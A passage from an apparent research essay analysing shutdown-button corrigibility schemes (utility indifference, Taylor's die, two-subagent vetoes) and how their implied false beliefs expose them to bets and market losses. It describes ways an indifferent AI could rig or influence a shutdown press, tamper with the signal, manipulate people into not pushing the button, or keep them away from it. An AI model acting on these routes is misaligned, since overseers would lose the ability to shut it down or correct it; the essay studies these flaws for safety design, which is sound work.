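The AI's preferred outcome can be much less likely than heads. Fallenstein replaces the coin with a lottery ticket and the arm with a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose a ticket costs £2 and has a one in 10 million chance of winning £5 million, so its buyer loses £1.50 on average. If the AI also builds the device, the ticket wins whenever the button isn't pressed, so the AI values the whole plan at nearly £5 million.

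Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of *Corrigibility*, calls this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The AI acts as if it could bring about almost any outcome by arranging for the button to be pressed if that outcome doesn't occur. It could use the same method for a risky investment or an experiment that will almost certainly fail.

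The device doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it fails to press the button after one losing ticket in a thousand. Cases without a press then include some losing tickets, and the implied probability of winning falls from 1 to about one in 10,000. That is still a thousand times the true probability, and it makes a £2 ticket seem worth about £500.

The same thing can happen without a shutdown button, when people are choosing between two goals for an AI. In Armstrong's later post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, an AI has a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of winning, and it can force people to choose either goal. If it makes them choose the first goal only when the ticket wins, the expected value of that goal, given that they choose it, rises from 0.1 to 1. Compensation that raises the second goal's value to match then guarantees the AI a value of 1, even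 though the ticket will probably lose.

### When the shutdown signal can fail

Armstrong's original method avoids this problem by compensating the AI for a random event after the press. Suppose that pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, and that the signal very occasionally fails to arrive. The AI switches to its shutdown goal only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. Its utility in that case is

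U_S − E[U_S | press, signal gets through ; a] + E[U_N | press, signal fails ; a]

In every other case, its utility is U_N. The average of the expression above is E[U_N | press, signal fails ; a], because the shutdown terms cancel again. A press is therefore worth the same amount whether or not the signal gets through, and the value of an action is

p(no press ; a) × E[U_N | no press ; a] + p(press ; a) × E[U_N | press, signal fails ; a]

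This is the expected value of the normal goal under an implied belief that the signal never gets through. The belief keeps the true probability of no press and assigns the whole probability of a press to the case in which the signal fails. The table below assumes a press has a probability of one half and one signal in a hundred fails.

| Case | True probability (p) | Weight (w) | Implied belief (r) |
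|---|---|---|---|
| No press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Press, signal gets through | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, signal fails | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 |

This AI would pay up to 50 pence for a contract that pays £1 if someone presses the button, which is the right price, but it is wrong about the wire. It would accept a penny for a contract that pays £1 if someone presses the button and the signal gets through, and lose 48.5 pence on average. A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Double indifference is better indifference*, notes that such an AI will accept bets at any odds against ever switching goals. Its bets also imply a false connection between the button and the wire, which always fails after a press in r but is equally likely to fail with or without a press in p.

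The newer design that Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* may have a similar flaw. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that these agents treat a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed.

An example in the discussion under *Double indifference is better indifference* shows why the improbability drive no longer works. An AI that wants paperclips builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper receives between one and ten units of material, with each number equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit, so it makes 5.5 on average. It can also press a button that changes the AI's goal from paperclips to staples. Suppose the AI designs the helper to press this button whenever it receives five units or fewer. With compensation for the press itself, only the cases with six to ten units count, so the plan is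 worth their average, 8. With compensation for the signal, the AI's reward after a press depends on how many paperclips the helper makes when it presses the button but the signal fails. The helper then has between one and five units, so the reward is 3 on average. The plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3, or 5.5, the same as if the helper never pressed the button.

More generally, if nobody can influence the signal and its failure makes no difference without a press, this AI chooses its first action like an agent that has the normal goal and believes the wire is broken. Such an agent has no reason to press the button after losing a lottery, because it doesn't think a press would do anything. But if the AI can tamper with the wire, it again has a reason to get the button pressed. It can make sure that someone presses the button and then block the signal only if its ticket wins. The implied belief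 covers only the cases in which the signal fails, and the ticket has won in all of them. Signal failure therefore has to be unriggable.

### A deal with a businessperson

Even if the AI can't touch the wire, it can still bet on whether the signal gets through. Fallenstein imagines that the signal has only a one in 10^100 chance of failing. The AI is intelligent enough to notice that its implied belief about the wire is very different from everyone else's, and that this makes a deal possible. It finds a businessperson with ten times as much money as it has, and promises to make sure that someone presses its shutdown button. If the signal gets through, the AI will give the businessperson everything it owns. If the signal fails, the businessperson will give the AI everything they own.

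Suppose the AI has £1 million and the businessperson has £10 million. In a fair bet, the businessperson would risk about 10^100 times as much as the AI, but the AI accepts ten times as much. The AI compares keeping its £1 million with arranging for the button to be pressed. Once the button is pressed, it acts as if the signal were certain to fail, which would leave it with £11 million. It therefore proposes the deal and almost certainly loses all its money to the businessperson.

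The AI also has to press its button, or get someone else to do it, because the bet only takes place if there is a press. Before it thought of the deal, it had no reason to want one, because it acted as if it would go on pursuing its normal goal with £1 million whether or not the button was pressed. Once the businessperson has agreed, a press is worth an extra £10 million to it. Armstrong's compensation makes the AI indifferent to whether the signal gets through, but not to whether the button is pressed. A press is worth the same to the AI as no press only as long as nothing it cares about depends on whether the signal fails. A bet on the signal changes that, so a market can bring back the incentive that the designers tried to remove.

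Once the signal gets through, the AI pursues its shutdown goal and may have no interest in paying the businessperson what it owes. The businessperson can guard against this by asking the AI to leave the money with a third party beforehand. The AI has no reason to refuse, because it acts as if it will get the money back.

A warranty can serve as the bet, so the AI doesn't need to find anyone willing to gamble. Suppose the company installing the shutdown wire offers to pay the AI's project £1 million if someone presses the button and the signal fails. This warranty is worth almost nothing, so the company might include it for free. But the AI now acts as if every press will bring in £1 million, which gives it a reason to cause one.

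A failed signal can also cause problems. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong points out that people would react strongly if they tried to change an AI's goal and failed. They might panic, try again or look for another way to shut it down. An AI that acts as if every press will fail therefore expects trouble after each one, and has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

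## How does weighting counterfactual worlds create a false independence assumption?

Instead of compensating an AI for a press, its designers could fix how much each goal counts in its decisions, whatever the real chance of a press. The AI would then gain nothing just by changing that chance. An article about Armstrong's utility indifference on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes a simple version in which the AI scores its actions by

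Score(a) = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press ; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press ; a]

Until it sees the button, this AI behaves as if a press has a probability of 0.25. If it could persuade the programmers to lower the true probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the weights would stay at 0.75 and 0.25, so it would have no reason to try.

### Tying the button to a lottery ticket

The AI can still change which outcomes come with a press. In the earlier plan, it buys a ticket for a £5 million lottery and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in every case without a press, and those cases have three quarters of the weight. The AI therefore acts as if it believed the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning, and values the plan at about £3.75 million if its shutdown goal doesn't involve money. With compensation for the press, the implied probability of winning was 1, and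 fixed weights lower it only because the cases where the ticket loses keep a quarter of the weight.

The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for a less arbitrary choice of weights. They describe the general aim in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. For example, an AI might maximise its reward signal but ignore its effect on the program that calculates the reward, so that it has no reason to rewrite the program. For the shutdown button, they wanted the AI to treat the probability of a press as fixed at a number equal to the true probability. The AI would look for an action that is best given that number and that also makes the number correct.

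With the scoring rule above, there may be no such action, as the Arbital article shows with an asteroid that has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth. Suppose the AI first treats the chance of a press as fixed at 10 per cent. It plans to press the button only if the asteroid hits, which lowers the implied chance of a hit to 10 per cent. But under this plan the true chance of a press is 99 per cent. If the AI treats that number as fixed, it does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses, because the implied chance of a hit is then 1 per cent. This second plan makes the true chance of a press 1 per cent, so the AI goes back to the first plan.

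### Setting the button instead of observing it

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal avoids the lottery trick by using the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to represent interventions. Schwarz explains the operation in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. A causal model has an equation for each variable that depends on others, and a value for each variable that doesn't. To set a variable, we replace its equation with the value we want and leave the other equations unchanged.

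With the device in place, one equation says that the button goes down if the ticket loses. When the AI conditions on "no press", it keeps this equation and infers that the ticket won. When it sets the button to unpressed, it deletes the equation, and the ticket still has a one in 10 million chance. The new scoring rule is

Score(a) = 0.75 × E[U_N | do(no press) ; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | do(press) ; a]

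and the device adds nothing to it. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong calls the first kind of reasoning an evidential counterfactual and the second a causal one.

The AI also deletes the equation that describes how people control the button. When it imagines the button unpressed, people still push it as often as usual but it doesn't go down, and when it imagines the button pressed, it has usually gone down without anyone pushing it. The Arbital article suggests that such an AI might misbehave because it gives little or no probability to the actual world, in which the button goes down when someone pushes it.

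### Taylor's die

Taylor showed how to get the same behaviour from an ordinary utility function and a rare random event. The AI can see the button but not a three-sided die, X, which lands on a or b with a very small probability ε each and is otherwise blank. If X lands on a, a mechanism stops the button from going down, even if someone pushes it. If it lands on b, a mechanism presses the button. If it is blank, the button goes down only when someone pushes it.

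Taylor writes U_a for the normal goal and U_b for the shutdown goal, to match the sides of the die, and gives the AI the utility function

U = q[X=a]U_a + (1−q)[X=b]U_b

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The expected utility of a policy π is therefore

ε × (q × E[U_a | X=a ; π] + (1−q) × E[U_b | X=b ; π])

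The factor ε is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the AI's choices. The die is independent of anything that happens before the button moves, so the AI can infer from "the die landed on a" only that the button will stay up. The first expectation therefore equals E[U_a | do(no press) ; π], and the second equals E[U_b | do(press) ; π].

Suppose the AI sees that the button has gone down. The die was almost certainly blank and someone pushed the button, but then the AI's utility is zero whatever it does. The button couldn't have gone down if the die had landed on a. The AI's choices therefore matter only if the die landed on b, so it pursues the shutdown goal. For the same reason, it pursues the normal goal if the button stays up. Before it sees the button's state, it maximises a weighted average of the two goals, and tends to gather resources and put off important decisions until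 then. It has no direct reason to press the button or guard it, because pushing it has no effect in the cases where the AI's choices matter.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give general conditions for a design of this kind. The designers need two unriggable events, one that can happen only if there is a press and one that can happen only if there isn't. Each event must be independent of the reward that goes with it, and the AI must never be able to rule out both events. The AI receives the first reward if the first event happens, the second if the second happens, and nothing otherwise. By their Theorem 11, the AI then maximises the first reward once a press is certain, and the second once a press is impossible.

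They apply this to the robot at the concert venue, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could serve more drinks. In the new version, the robot gains a point for serving a customer if a human has checked them and found valid ID, and loses a point if the human found none. It scores zero for serving unchecked customers. The robot no longer gains anything by handing out extra wristbands, because a human who checks a customer also corrects the wristband.

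### Bets on the button

Suppose people push the button with probability 0.2, q is one half, and a pound is worth the same to the AI under both goals. The AI acts as if the die had landed on a or b, with equal probability. Nobody can see the die, so people push the button with probability 0.2 in either case. The implied probability that someone pushes the button and it goes down is therefore 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The other implied beliefs follow the same way.

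| Outcome | True probability (p) | Implied belief (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed, pressed | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Not pushed, pressed | almost 0 | 0.4 |
| Pushed, not pressed | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The last column also gives the AI's fair price, in pounds, for a contract that pays £1 in each case. The AI will pay up to 40 pence for a contract on the button going down by itself and up to 10 pence for one on the button failing when someone pushes it, though both are almost worthless. It will also sell a contract on "pushed and pressed" for a little over 10 pence, though it pays out 20 pence on average, and one on "neither" for a little over 40 pence, though it pays out 80 pence on average.

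A trader could combine the two worthless contracts into one that pays £1 if the button goes down without being pushed or stays up after being pushed. The AI will pay up to 50 pence for this contract, which pays out only once in a million times if ε is one in a million.

These prices are consistent, and they pass the first section's test for independence, since 0.1 is 0.2 × 0.5. The AI will pay 50 pence for a bet that the button goes down, with the bet called off if nobody pushes it. It will pay the same if the bet is instead called off when someone pushes it. The first bet is actually worth almost £1 and the second almost nothing. As in the earlier example of rain and late trains, the weights exactly cancel a real correlation.

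The AI correctly prices a push at 20 pence. But even after it watches someone push the button, it keeps its price for a press at 50 pence until it sees whether the button has gone down. And if it sees a pressed button but not what happened beforehand, it still prices a push at 20 pence, although someone almost certainly pushed it.

The designers could correct the AI's price for a press by setting 1 − q to 0.2. The four implied probabilities, in the order of the table, would then be 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64. The AI would correctly price a push and a press at 20 pence each, but it would still pay 32 pence for the contract that pays only if one happens without the other.

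### How the goals affect the price

Money may be more useful for one goal than for the other. Suppose an extra pound adds m_a to the AI's utility under the normal goal and m_b under the shutdown goal, and the stakes are small enough that these values stay the same. The AI considers buying, for x pounds, a contract that pays £1 if the button goes down. If the die lands on a, the AI loses x. If it lands on b, the AI gains 1 − x. Leaving out ε, the contract changes its expected utility by

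(1−q) × m_b × (1−x) − q × m_a × x

The fair price is the value of x that makes this zero:

x = (1−q)m_b / (q m_a + (1−q)m_b)

If q is one half and money is nine times as useful under the normal goal as under the shutdown goal, the AI prices a press at 10 pence. If money is useless under the shutdown goal, the price is zero, and the AI will sell the contract for any positive amount, like the AI that gets compensation for a press. The formula also shows that rescaling a goal affects the price in the same way as changing q. For example, doubling every utility under the shutdown goal is equivalent to doubling the ratio of 1 − q to q.

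None of this depends on how often people push the button, so the AI's price for a press doesn't reveal its true probability. In this example, the price happens to be the correct 20 pence if q is one half and money is four times as useful under the normal goal.

Called-off bets are more informative. If the bet on a press is called off when nobody pushes the button, both terms are multiplied by 0.2. If it is called off when someone does, both are multiplied by 0.8. The common factor cancels, so the fair price is x in both cases. Whatever the values of q, m_a and m_b, the AI will therefore pay the same for a press after a push as for a press without one, provided that a push doesn't itself change how useful money is. The only exceptions are designs where money is useless under both goals, because then the AI has no fair price for anything.

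### When people push and nothing happens

Taylor's second problem, which she credits to Yudkowsky, comes from the same false independence. If the button doesn't work, people will probably try something else, as with the failed signal in the previous section. In Taylor's example, they use bombs. This would almost never happen in reality, because the button almost never fails. But the AI's normal goal counts only when the die lands on a, and in that case the button always fails.

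Suppose the normal goal is worth 100 if people leave the AI alone and nothing if they bomb it, and they will bomb it whenever the button fails. People still push the button a fifth of the time, so the AI values the normal goal at 80. It will give up any amount of that value below 20 to prevent the bombing, if doing so doesn't affect the shutdown goal. For an unmodified agent with accurate beliefs and the normal goal, preventing the bombing would be worth 100 × 0.2 × ε, or 0.00002 if ε is one in a million.

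The AI might manipulate people so that they don't interfere after the button fails. It could also persuade them never to push the button, which would also prevent the bombing. The design was supposed to remove any reason to influence whether people push the button, but it does so only if a push has no other consequences. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic.

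In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong explains that the designers want to know how well the AI would do if people decided not to press the button, but the design includes cases in which people tried to press it and failed. He adds in *The best value indifference method (so far)* that the AI can expect resistance when the button goes down even though nobody wanted it to.

Making the die's special results rarer doesn't help. It makes a failed button less likely in reality, but the probability of those results, ε, cancels out of the AI's decisions, so the AI prepares for a failure just as carefully even if ε is one in a trillion.

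### Two subagents and a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) divide an AI into two subagents, one for each counterfactual world. One maximises the normal goal, with the button set to unpressed. The other maximises the shutdown goal, with the button set to pressed. The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. Otherwise, it takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

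Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to start by betting all their influence on the button. The first gives the second control of the AI if the button is pressed, in return for control if it isn't. Each is certain that the button will end up in its favour, so each thinks it is gaining control and giving up nothing. Once the AI sees the button, the subagent whose goal matches the button's state is in charge. The veto is meant to keep shutdown possible until then. If the first subagent wanted to build a helper that pursued only the normal goal and resisted shutdown, the second would probably veto it, because it would expect the helper to do worse than the default action under the shutdown goal.

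This design replaces Taylor's fixed weights with bargaining. In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth says that the whole AI's probability of a button press would mostly reflect each subagent's bargaining power rather than what the AI knows about the button.

Taylor commented that the AI would bet heavily on the button being independent of people pushing it, and so could lose money to an agent that knew the two weren't independent. Wentworth replied that this didn't necessarily rule out the proposal, since he expected agents that accept correction to be inefficient in at least some ways, but he wanted to avoid the problem if possible. He suggested adding a third subagent that would use the accurate world model and care only about making money from the other two. Its trades should correct the AI's probabilities, but he didn't know whether they would also give the AI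 a reason to influence the button.

Another commenter objected that the subagents believe in a world where buttons press themselves. The AI therefore has no coherent probability for a press, since one subagent puts it at 1 and the other at 0. The subagents also have no reason to let people reach the button. They have staked everything on its position, so they would welcome putting it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could hide it or cut its wires. Wentworth confirmed that the second subagent wouldn't veto cutting off people's access by removing the button, because it expects a press regardless. But he argued that neither subagent would tamper with the signal that reports the button's position. Each expects that position to favour it, so an inaccurate signal could only hurt it.

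The same commenter had first asked whether the subagents might agree to a version of the lottery trick. Suppose the AI may win a lottery that brings it many paperclips and gives it control of the button. There are three equally likely cases:

| Case | Value to the first subagent | Value to the second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| The button goes down | 0 | 0 |
| The button stays up | 0 | 0 |
| The AI wins and controls the button | 6 | −6 |

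If the subagents used ordinary conditioning, both would want the AI to leave the button up after a win. The first would then expect 3, the average of 0 and 6 over the cases without a press, instead of 0. The second would expect 0, the result in the only case with a press, instead of −3, the average of 0 and −6. Wentworth replied that the do-operator prevents this. Each subagent sets the button in all three cases, including the one where the AI supposedly controls it, so the first expects 2 and the second expects −2 whatever the AI plans to do with the button.

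Wentworth agreed with another objection, that each subagent would have to be very mistaken about the chance of shutdown and that this might distort its other beliefs. Elsewhere, he pointed out that any agent using causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause, acts as if it believed a model with the do-operator applied. The operator is part of how the agent plans, and its actual beliefs can stay accurate. This answers the worry about distorted beliefs well, if designers can keep the planning separate from the world model. The subagents would still accept the bad bets, though, because they decide which bets to accept by planning.

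Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of their claim that the AI wouldn't try to influence the button, and mentioned bets with outsiders as a possible problem. Even a single called-off bet can be a problem. Suppose a trader offers the AI a contract that costs £700,000 and pays £1 million if nobody pushes the button. If the button stays up, the trader refunds the full price instead. The first subagent expects the refund, so it has no objection. The second is certain that the button will go down and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody will push it, so it wants to accept if it values money. In reality, the button goes down only when someone pushes it, so the AI can only get its money back or lose it.

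Once the AI has accepted, the second subagent can raise its expected winnings by £200,000 by making sure nobody pushes the button. The first subagent still expects a refund and has no reason to veto this if it costs nothing. So the two may agree to keep people away from the button, even though one of them was included to make shutdown possible.

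## Can other traders take such an agent's money?

Taylor's AI will pay up to 50 pence for a contract that pays £1 if the button goes down without being pushed or stays up after being pushed. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor suggests that a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs might sell it such a contract. That is an excellent trade for the seller, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the contract pays out about once in a million times.

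### Fixed weights

All the AI's prices at a given moment come from one probability distribution, r, so Kemeny and Lehman's theorem rules out a Dutch book. For example, a trader who sells the AI all four contracts on the push and the button collects 10, 40, 10 and 40 pence, which adds up to £1. Exactly one contract pays out £1, so neither side gains.

Spreading the bets over time doesn't help the trader either, as long as the weights stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's strategy against agents who plan to update their probabilities by any rule other than conditionalisation. An agent that conditionalises will, after learning something, price a bet on an event at what it would earlier have paid for the same bet, called off unless the thing learned turned out to be true. Brian Skyrms proved that an agent who always does this is safe from Lewis's strategy.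 An AI with fixed weights also conditionalises, but using r instead of p. After seeing a push, Taylor's AI prices a bet on a press at 50 pence, the same price it would have paid beforehand for a bet on a press that is called off if there is no push.

An AI that gets compensation for a press is vulnerable to something close to a Dutch book. Its implied probability of a press is zero, so it is as willing to give away a press contract as to keep it. A trader who takes one for free gains £1 at the AI's expense if somebody presses the button, and otherwise neither of them gains or loses anything.

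An indifferent AI with fixed weights loses money even though its prices are consistent. To profit from those prices, a trader has to know that buttons go down when people push them, a fact the AI's world model also contains.

### Weights that change

Suppose the designers give a press a weight of 0.5 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday, although nobody has learned anything. A trader can sell the AI a press contract for 50 pence on Monday and buy it back for 25 pence on Tuesday. The trader makes 25 pence whether or not anyone presses the button.

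This trader has to know on Monday that the price will fall. But if the AI is willing to bet on its own future weights, a trader can make a certain profit without knowing that. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that the designers will lower the weight to 0.25, and considers their decision unrelated to whether anyone will press the button. The trader sells it two bets. The first costs 50 pence and pays £1 on a press, but the trader refunds it in full if the weight doesn't fall. The second costs 12.5 pence and pays 25 pence if the weight falls. If the weight doesn't fall, the AI gets its refund on the first bet and loses 12.5 pence on the second. If it does fall, the AI makes 12.5 pence on the second bet, but then sells the first one back for 25 pence, half of what it paid. Either way, it loses 12.5 pence overall. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised bets like these against people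 who don't trust their own future probabilities.

Designers could create this problem by trying to make the AI's prices more accurate. Suppose they keep resetting the weight on a press to whatever the world model currently predicts. People push the button a fifth of the time, so in the morning the AI prices a press at 20 pence. It still treats the push and the press as independent, so it also asks 20 pence for a press contract that is refunded unless somebody pushes. Once somebody pushes, the designers' rule raises the weight to almost 1, and the AI will pay almost £1 for the same contract.

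In the morning, a trader buys the refundable contract from the AI for 20 pence and sells the AI a second contract for 16 pence that pays 80 pence if somebody pushes the button. If nobody does, the trader gets the 20 pence back and keeps the 16 pence. If somebody does, the trader sells the first contract back to the AI for a profit of almost 80 pence, which covers nearly all of the payout on the second. The trader makes about 16 pence either way. With the weight fixed at 0.2, the AI would still lose money on average, but no trader could be certain of a profit.

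An AI that knows its weights will change might avoid some of these traps. On Monday, it has no reason to pay 50 pence for a contract it expects to sell for 25 pence on Tuesday. The AI could also make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Thornley recommends this for agents that have no preference between some of their options and whose trades might otherwise leave them paying for something they could have had for free. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past events affect a present choice, but Thornley replies that designers only need resolute choice to be possible. It suits an AI with changing weights less well, because an AI that sticks to Monday's plan disregards the weights its designers gave it on Tuesday.

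### A broker in the middle

Even if the weights never change, a broker can make a certain profit by trading with the AI and with someone who has accurate beliefs. The AI will sell a contract on "pushed and pressed" for a little over 10 pence, and the accurate trader will pay almost 20 pence for it. The broker buys at 11 pence, sells at 19 and keeps 8 pence whatever happens to the button. On average, the AI loses 9 pence and the accurate trader gains a penny.

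David Christensen described this kind of arrangement in 1991. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, calls it a Double Agent Dutch Book, a set of simultaneous bets that guarantees a bookmaker a profit from two people whose probabilities differ. Their combined loss matters most if they share their money. In one of Christensen's examples, his wife is more pessimistic about the weather than he is, so a bookmaker could take money from their joint account. A company would have the same problem if its indifferent AI and an accurate forecasting program traded from one account. Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents also share their money and have opposite beliefs about a press, but the bookmaker can't exploit them because each would veto the trade the other wanted.

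Christensen thinks that a couple who disagree about the weather may both be perfectly rational. He also notes that any Dutch book made against one person over time has the same structure as one made against the couple, with the person's later self in place of the spouse, and concludes that those books don't show irrationality either. Miller disagrees, arguing that all these losses happen because one part of a system produces a wrong value and no other part can detect and correct it. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine failure, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Miller concludes that we have no principled reason to condemn only ordinary Dutch books.

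The case of the AI with fixed weights differs from those of the couple and the generals because nobody in the trade is mistaken about the facts. The AI's world model agrees with the accurate trader, so the two could share all their evidence without changing the AI's prices. The broker makes money because the AI and the trader differ in how much they value a pound in each outcome. Insurance brokers make money from the same kind of difference, and nobody takes that as a sign that their customers are irrational.

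### How fast the money goes

The size of these losses depends on the prices traders negotiate. To measure the effect of the implied belief, suppose the odds are fair according to p, so that £1 staked on outcome o returns 1/p(o) pounds if o happens. Suppose also that the AI's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Its best strategy is then to divide all its money among the outcomes in proportion to r. John Kelly of Bell Labs analysed this way of betting in 1956.

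If outcome o happens, the AI's wealth is multiplied by r(o)/p(o). The average change in the logarithm of its wealth is therefore

Σ p(o) × log(r(o)/p(o)) = −D(p‖r)

D(p‖r) is the relative entropy of p and r. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and losing one bit means losing half the money.

Suppose Taylor's AI bets like this every day, with a new die roll each time. The table leaves out the one day in a million when the button and the push disagree.

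| Outcome | True probability (p) | Wealth multiplied by, if the press weight is 0.5 | Wealth multiplied by, if the press weight is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed, pressed | 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8 |

With a press weight of 0.5, the AI's wealth halves every day, whether or not people push the button, so £1 million would shrink to £977 in ten days. With the weight set to the true value of 0.2, the AI loses about 0.72 bits a day on average. If people pushed the button on two of the ten days, £1 million would shrink to about £6,700.

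In the second case, r gives the correct probability for a push and for a press, and is wrong only in treating them as independent. D(p‖r) is then the mutual information between the two events, which measures how much we learn about one by observing the other. So the false independence assumption alone accounts for 0.72 bits, and the other 0.28 bits in the first case come from pricing a press at 50 pence instead of 20. Kelly found that a private tip about a race can raise the growth rate of a gambler's wealth by the mutual information between the tip and the result. Here the tip is the push, which everyone can see, including the AI, but the AI bets as if it hadn't seen it.

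The AI doesn't lose money on average at these odds. On the one day in a million when the button and the push disagree, its wealth is multiplied by 500,000, which exactly makes up for the days when it halves. A trader who offers fair odds will almost always profit at the AI's expense, but the trader's expected profit is zero. To gain on average, the trader has to charge more than the fair price, like the seller who got 50 pence for an almost worthless contract.

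Other indifferent AIs would be ruined sooner. If Taylor's AI valued every pound equally, it would bet everything on the button and the push disagreeing, and would almost certainly be broke after a day. An AI with compensation for the press bets nothing on a press, which makes D(p‖r) infinite, and the first press bankrupts it.

### Do markets drive such agents out?

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that traders with inaccurate beliefs eventually lose their wealth to those with accurate ones, provided that all the traders are equally patient and can buy and sell contracts on every outcome. Their attitudes to risk make no difference in the long run, because they also choose how much to save. The theorem would also apply to an AI with fixed weights, because the AI trades just as someone who believed r would.

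In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed how patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's long-run survival depends on the logarithm of their discount factor minus D(p‖r). The discount factor is how much they value consumption in the next round compared with this one. An AI that loses 0.72 bits a round could therefore survive only if the accurate traders' discount factors were less than about 61 per cent of its own, and hardly anyone is that impatient if a round lasts a day.

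Blume and Easley also showed that accurate traders may not win if the market has no contracts for some outcomes. This probably applies to shutdown buttons, since exchanges don't normally list contracts on them. The theorems describe what happens after very many rounds, but people might press an AI's button only once. The theorems are more relevant to an AI that people pause every evening for maintenance, if outsiders can bet on the pauses.

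### Two boxes for sale

An agent can lose money by ignoring a correlation even if nobody has modified its objective. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. He knows her predictions are right three times in four. Whichever box he takes has only a one in four chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average.

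Under causal decision theory, he should still buy a box. His choice can't change a prediction the seller has already made, so he uses the probabilities he had before choosing. At least one of the boxes must contain money, so he must give one of them a probability of at least one half of containing it. He therefore expects to make at least 50 cents by buying that box.

The buyer ignores the connection between his choice and the prediction, much as Taylor's AI ignores the connection between the push and the button. But once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this change of mind to construct a Dutch book. On Monday, the seller offers not to bring the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as any outsider would, to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the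 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

An AI with fixed weights wouldn't pay to avoid tomorrow's trades, because they look as profitable to it today as they will tomorrow. If its weights are about to change, though, it might pay. Suppose it prices a press contract at 50 pence on Monday, and expects that on Tuesday its price will have fallen to 25 pence and it will accept a trader's offer of 26 pence for one. On Monday, it counts that sale as a loss of 24 pence, so it would pay the trader 20 pence not to make the offer.

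Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only has to predict the buyer better than chance, if she adjusts the prize. This is their reply to the defence of causal decision theory that she couldn't predict the buyer well enough. They point to an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost in about 2.2 million rounds against people. Traders who deal with an indifferent AI don't need this skill, because they only have to ask for its prices.

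One can also concede the losses and still defend each choice as rational. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes three boxes whose contents depend on a prediction. When causal decision theory compares them in pairs, it recommends B over A, C over B and A over C, so someone who follows it may pay to change a choice they have just made. Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person acts rationally but together they ruin a shared resource. Here the people are one agent at different times, and none of them can bind the others. The comparison fits an AI with changing weights quite well, since each trade is good by the weights it has at the time.

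### Has the AI lost anything?

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first scenario a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. That objection is harder to make against an AI with fixed weights. The buyer of the box wants his dollar back wherever the $3 turns out to be. But Taylor's AI loses almost all its money when the die is blank, and in those cases its utility is zero however much money it has.

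The AI's betting goes extremely well by its own objective. In half of the cases that count, by weight, the button and the push disagree and the AI's wealth grows by a factor of 500,000. In the other half, its wealth halves. The average logarithm of these two factors is the same as if its wealth grew by a factor of 500 every day. Mr Smith, who has no use for money if his wife dies, can also lose every pound he bets on her operation without having made a mistake.

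A guaranteed loss is much better evidence of irrationality, because it also happens in the cases that the AI's objective counts. When the AI buys a contract for 50 pence and sells it back for 25, it has less money in every outcome, so it does worse by both Monday's and Tuesday's weights. The fault may still lie with the designers, who keep changing the weights.

The designers also have reason to worry about the losses that the AI's objective ignores. They chose the weights so that the AI would leave the button alone, not because they care only about worlds in which a die jams the button. In the world they almost certainly live in, the die is blank and their AI gives half its budget to strangers every day. That leaves less money for its normal goal and gives the strangers more to spend on whatever they like. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if an agent loses money voluntarily, other people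 have an incentive to put it in situations where it will, so traders would have a reason to look for indifferent AIs. The losses show that the AI's objective differs from what its designers want, but they don't show that the AI reasons badly.

### Refusing to bet

If the designers forbade the AI to bet, the ban wouldn't cover a free warranty on the shutdown wire, and it wouldn't make the AI take precautions that only matter after someone presses the shutdown button.

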